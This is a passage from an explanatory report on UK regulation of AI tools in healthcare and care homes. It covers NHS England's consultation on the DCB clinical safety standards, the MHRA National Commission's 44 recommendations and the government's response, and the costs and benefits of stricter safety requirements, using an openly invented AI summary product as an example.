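NHS England says the public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026 and was mainly for people with current experience of the standards. Care workers who had never heard of DCB0160 were therefore unlikely to respond, although their views on the paperwork might have been useful.

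The questionnaire's 41 questions were divided into three parts: the respondent's background, the requirements in the specifications, and guidance and wider support. NHS England said that any changes to the specifications would probably come from answers to the second part, but the questions about AI, accessibility, involving patients, small organisations and compliance were all in the third. Support for involving residents could therefore lead to advice rather than the requirement campaigners had hoped for.

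This isn't certain. The second part also invited respondents to propose missing requirements, and one possible answer to the question on accessibility was to make accessibility mandatory. NHS England plans to publish a report on the responses, with a proposed approach to revising the standards. It says it may be able to update templates and guidance quickly, but that other changes will need longer work with suppliers and professional bodies. Until the standards are revised, buyers have to use the 2018 versions.

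### How far organisations comply

NHS England says the standards have produced thousands of trained clinical safety officers. That figure doesn't show how many products have a current safety case, or how many hospitals and care homes have written their own. Neither the consultation nor its supporting information gives a compliance rate.

Focus group participants consistently said that compliance varied and that current enforcement was insufficient. They wanted better tracking, clearer consequences for organisations that don't comply, and closer links with inspection. They were also worried about very old systems, and others in regular use, that do not properly follow the standards. Because participants see the documents, or notice when there aren't any, it is reasonable to believe that non-compliance is a real problem, though their comments can't show how common it is.

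Even less is visible in social care. The groups representing the sector described their own challenges, and NHS England asked how guidance could help smaller organisations with limited resources. If NHS England followed the suggestion about inspection, CQC might one day ask to see a care home's safety case.

A long list of NHS customers is weak evidence that a product is safe, because each customer may have assumed that another had checked the supplier's safety case.

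### The National Commission and its call for evidence

The DCB standards are only part of the system under review. The MHRA set up a National Commission in September 2025 to advise on a new framework for regulating AI in healthcare. Its remit went beyond medical devices to accountability, clinical practice and how organisations govern their use of AI (National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, 2026).

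HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 761 people and organisations answered the call for evidence, and that 73 per cent of respondents disagreed or strongly disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety. According to MHRA, most healthcare professionals, healthcare providers and industry respondents wanted "significant reform" but not a "complete overhaul". Patients and the public were split, with 34 per cent for reform and 35 per cent for an overhaul.

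According to techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, two-thirds of industry respondents had another complaint, that the framework restricts innovation. Both complaints can be right. One manufacturer may be delayed for two years by an approved body's questions, while another sells similar software straight away because it makes milder claims in its brochure.

The Commission's chair and deputy chair note that people's views became more nuanced when they could discuss real examples and trade-offs. The 73 per cent figure is good evidence that those who chose to respond were dissatisfied, but it doesn't show which rule has failed.

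### The 44 recommendations

The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, 23 concern regulation throughout a product's life, 11 concern the responsibilities of manufacturers, providers, professionals and others, and 10 concern trust and transparency.

The best-known recommendation is for staged authorisation, which the Commission compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new model would first be used under close supervision and within tight limits, and would have to perform well there to receive fuller authorisation. HTN reports that this could involve healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI, with extra risk controls. This approach is sensible because testing before launch can't show how staff will behave. But a small care home would struggle to qualify, so the early evidence would probably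 come from large hospitals. A falls flag that did well on a hospital ward with nurses always present would still need testing in a home with two care workers on at night.

The Commission found that self-declaration leaves buyers with limited understanding of many Class I devices, and the recommendations aim for clearer classification. According to techUK, they include lighter oversight where evidence shows that risk is low, and clarity about which administrative and low-risk tools are not devices. They also include regulating the medical functions within a larger product, such as an ambient voice tool, separately from the rest. Much depends on who decides that a function is low-risk, because the invented summary looks administrative but its hazard log lists death as a possible outcome.

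Recommendation 28 would have manufacturers and healthcare providers divide their responsibilities in the contract, including who operates each risk control. This may be the easiest recommendation for a buyer to adopt now. The contract for the invented record could name the senior care worker's check, and the home's manager would have to decide before signing whether she can staff it at night. But a supplier with a good lawyer might unfairly assign every check to the home, including some that no home could carry out.

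The Commission also wants the public to be able to search for safety information about a particular AI device, including adverse incidents, according to *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. This would help relatives as well as buyers, but only if people report incidents. So few do now that a search might give false reassurance.

Other recommendations would strengthen the MHRA's enforcement powers, possibly with financial penalties, and introduce the pre-approved change plans that the FDA already allows. Mondaq expects the new emphasis on monitoring to put a greater burden on organisations that provide or adopt AI, since they would have to collect performance data and respond to it.

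### What the government accepted

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The response makes no immediate legal changes and sets ten priorities for the next year, according to a law firm's summary, Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). The table lists the main commitments that have dates and their possible effects on the invented product.

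| Expected | Commitment | Possible effect on the invented product |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Draft guidance on change plans approved in advance | The manufacturer could plan updates to a falls flag that it sells as a device |
| By spring 2027 | Consultation on which software is a device, and in which class | The summary's status could change |
| By spring 2027 | A detailed implementation plan, followed by annual progress reports | Buyers could see who has to do what, and by when |
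| Mostly during 2027 | Guidance on usability and human factors, representative data and general-purpose AI models | MHRA might expect evidence of how staff use the falls flag |

The consultation on classification could matter most. MHRA intends to revise how it assesses a product's intended purpose to account for the software's function, design and context of use. This could end the different treatment of identical summarisers and distinguish a GP who edits her own note from a care worker who reads about a resident she has never met. But the proposals include possible exemptions for some software, which might leave more products outside device law than the current rules do.

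MHRA will explore voluntary "master files" for manufacturers that can't inspect the training data of a language model they buy. In other areas of regulation, a supplier gives the regulator a master file of confidential technical information, which other companies can then refer to in their applications. The invented manufacturer could benefit if the model's owner chose to take part.

Two further changes could involve MHRA more directly with live products. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) says the third phase of AI Airlock, MHRA's programme for testing regulatory approaches, will concentrate on monitoring after launch. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) says the government's health bill would allow a future licensing system in which MHRA could assess devices instead of relying on approved bodies.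 Later regulations would have to set out the details.

Most of this concerns healthcare and medical devices. A care home using an AI summary that medical device law doesn't cover would gain from better contracts, and perhaps from the work of a planned group on responsibilities, whose members include CQC. The promised AI Readiness Toolbox is meant to help healthcare organisations prepare for AI.

In *How to seize the growing opportunities of AI and technology ahead*, Jennifer Dixon, a member of the Commission who runs the Health Foundation, distinguishes a model's accuracy from what happens when people use it, including whether it is usable as intended, whether clinicians and patients find it fair, and whether staff have invented unsafe workarounds. She thinks such questions about use may well be beyond MHRA's scope, even for devices. These questions are much closer to the work of a deploying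 organisation under DCB0160, so what NHS England does with that standard matters at least as much to a care home as what MHRA does with the 44 recommendations.

### The case against stricter standards

Many people worry that more rules would keep useful tools from patients. One healthcare professional told the Commission that the route into the NHS already feels "too restrictive", and an industry organisation warned that excessive rules could hold back beneficial technologies. Some participants in NHS England's focus groups said small, innovative companies may find the standards particularly hard to meet. techUK has asked for "a low-risk fast track" alongside a full route for riskier products.

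The cost of a safety file is harder for a small company to bear. Suppose, using invented figures, that the file for a care record takes 60 days of work at £500 a day, or £30,000. A company with 100 homes spends £300 per home, while a new company with five homes spends £6,000 per home and might give up even if its product were safer. Residents can also lose out, because if an AI summary omits fewer instructions than a tired night worker does at a spoken handover, they are left with the worse handover for every month the summary is delayed.

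The opposing argument is that a hazard nobody analyses stays in the product, and the people who use the product have to deal with it. The company with five homes cares for about 200 residents, and its small size doesn't reduce their risk of choking. One public body told the Commission that responsibility should be explicit and shared "rather than implicitly pushed onto frontline clinicians". In a care home, that responsibility could fall on an agency worker who has never heard of the hazard.

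Informal involvement doesn't prevent this. Suppose the small company holds excellent monthly meetings with residents, and a resident points out that summaries sometimes omit a diet instruction. Without a hazard log, nobody has to rate the risk, test a correction or tell the other four homes. Conscientious staff may do all of this anyway, but a buyer can't check, and the knowledge may be lost when the employee who ran the meetings leaves.

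Neither side has much data. Two-thirds of industry respondents think the rules restrict innovation, but their opinion doesn't show how many safe products failed to reach patients. Critics of light regulation can't say how many people unassessed software has harmed, partly because so few people report incidents. On the available evidence, the objection to stricter standards is convincing about the cost of the paperwork, but much less so about the cost of the safety analysis it documents. A company shouldn't sell AI summaries to care homes if it can't afford to find out how often they omit a swallowing instruction.

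Tiers could reduce the burden, and the focus groups liked the idea, but their effect depends on how they are assigned. If the manufacturer's description decided the tier, the invented summary would probably count as a low-risk administrative tool. If the tier depended on the worst harm an error could plausibly cause, the summary would need a full analysis, while a feature that reminds staff to weigh residents might need only a page.

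Even a full analysis can be short. The company with five homes might spend 15 days, at £1,500 a home, covering its ten worst hazards, the tests of its controls and the checks that each home must make. Deploying organisations could save time too. If 100 homes each spend five days writing a DCB0160 safety case from scratch, the total is 500 days. If the manufacturer drafts the common parts in ten days and each home spends one day adapting them, the total is 110 days. NHS England could support this without waiting for a new law, since its consultation asked about both standard templates and technology that many organisations share.
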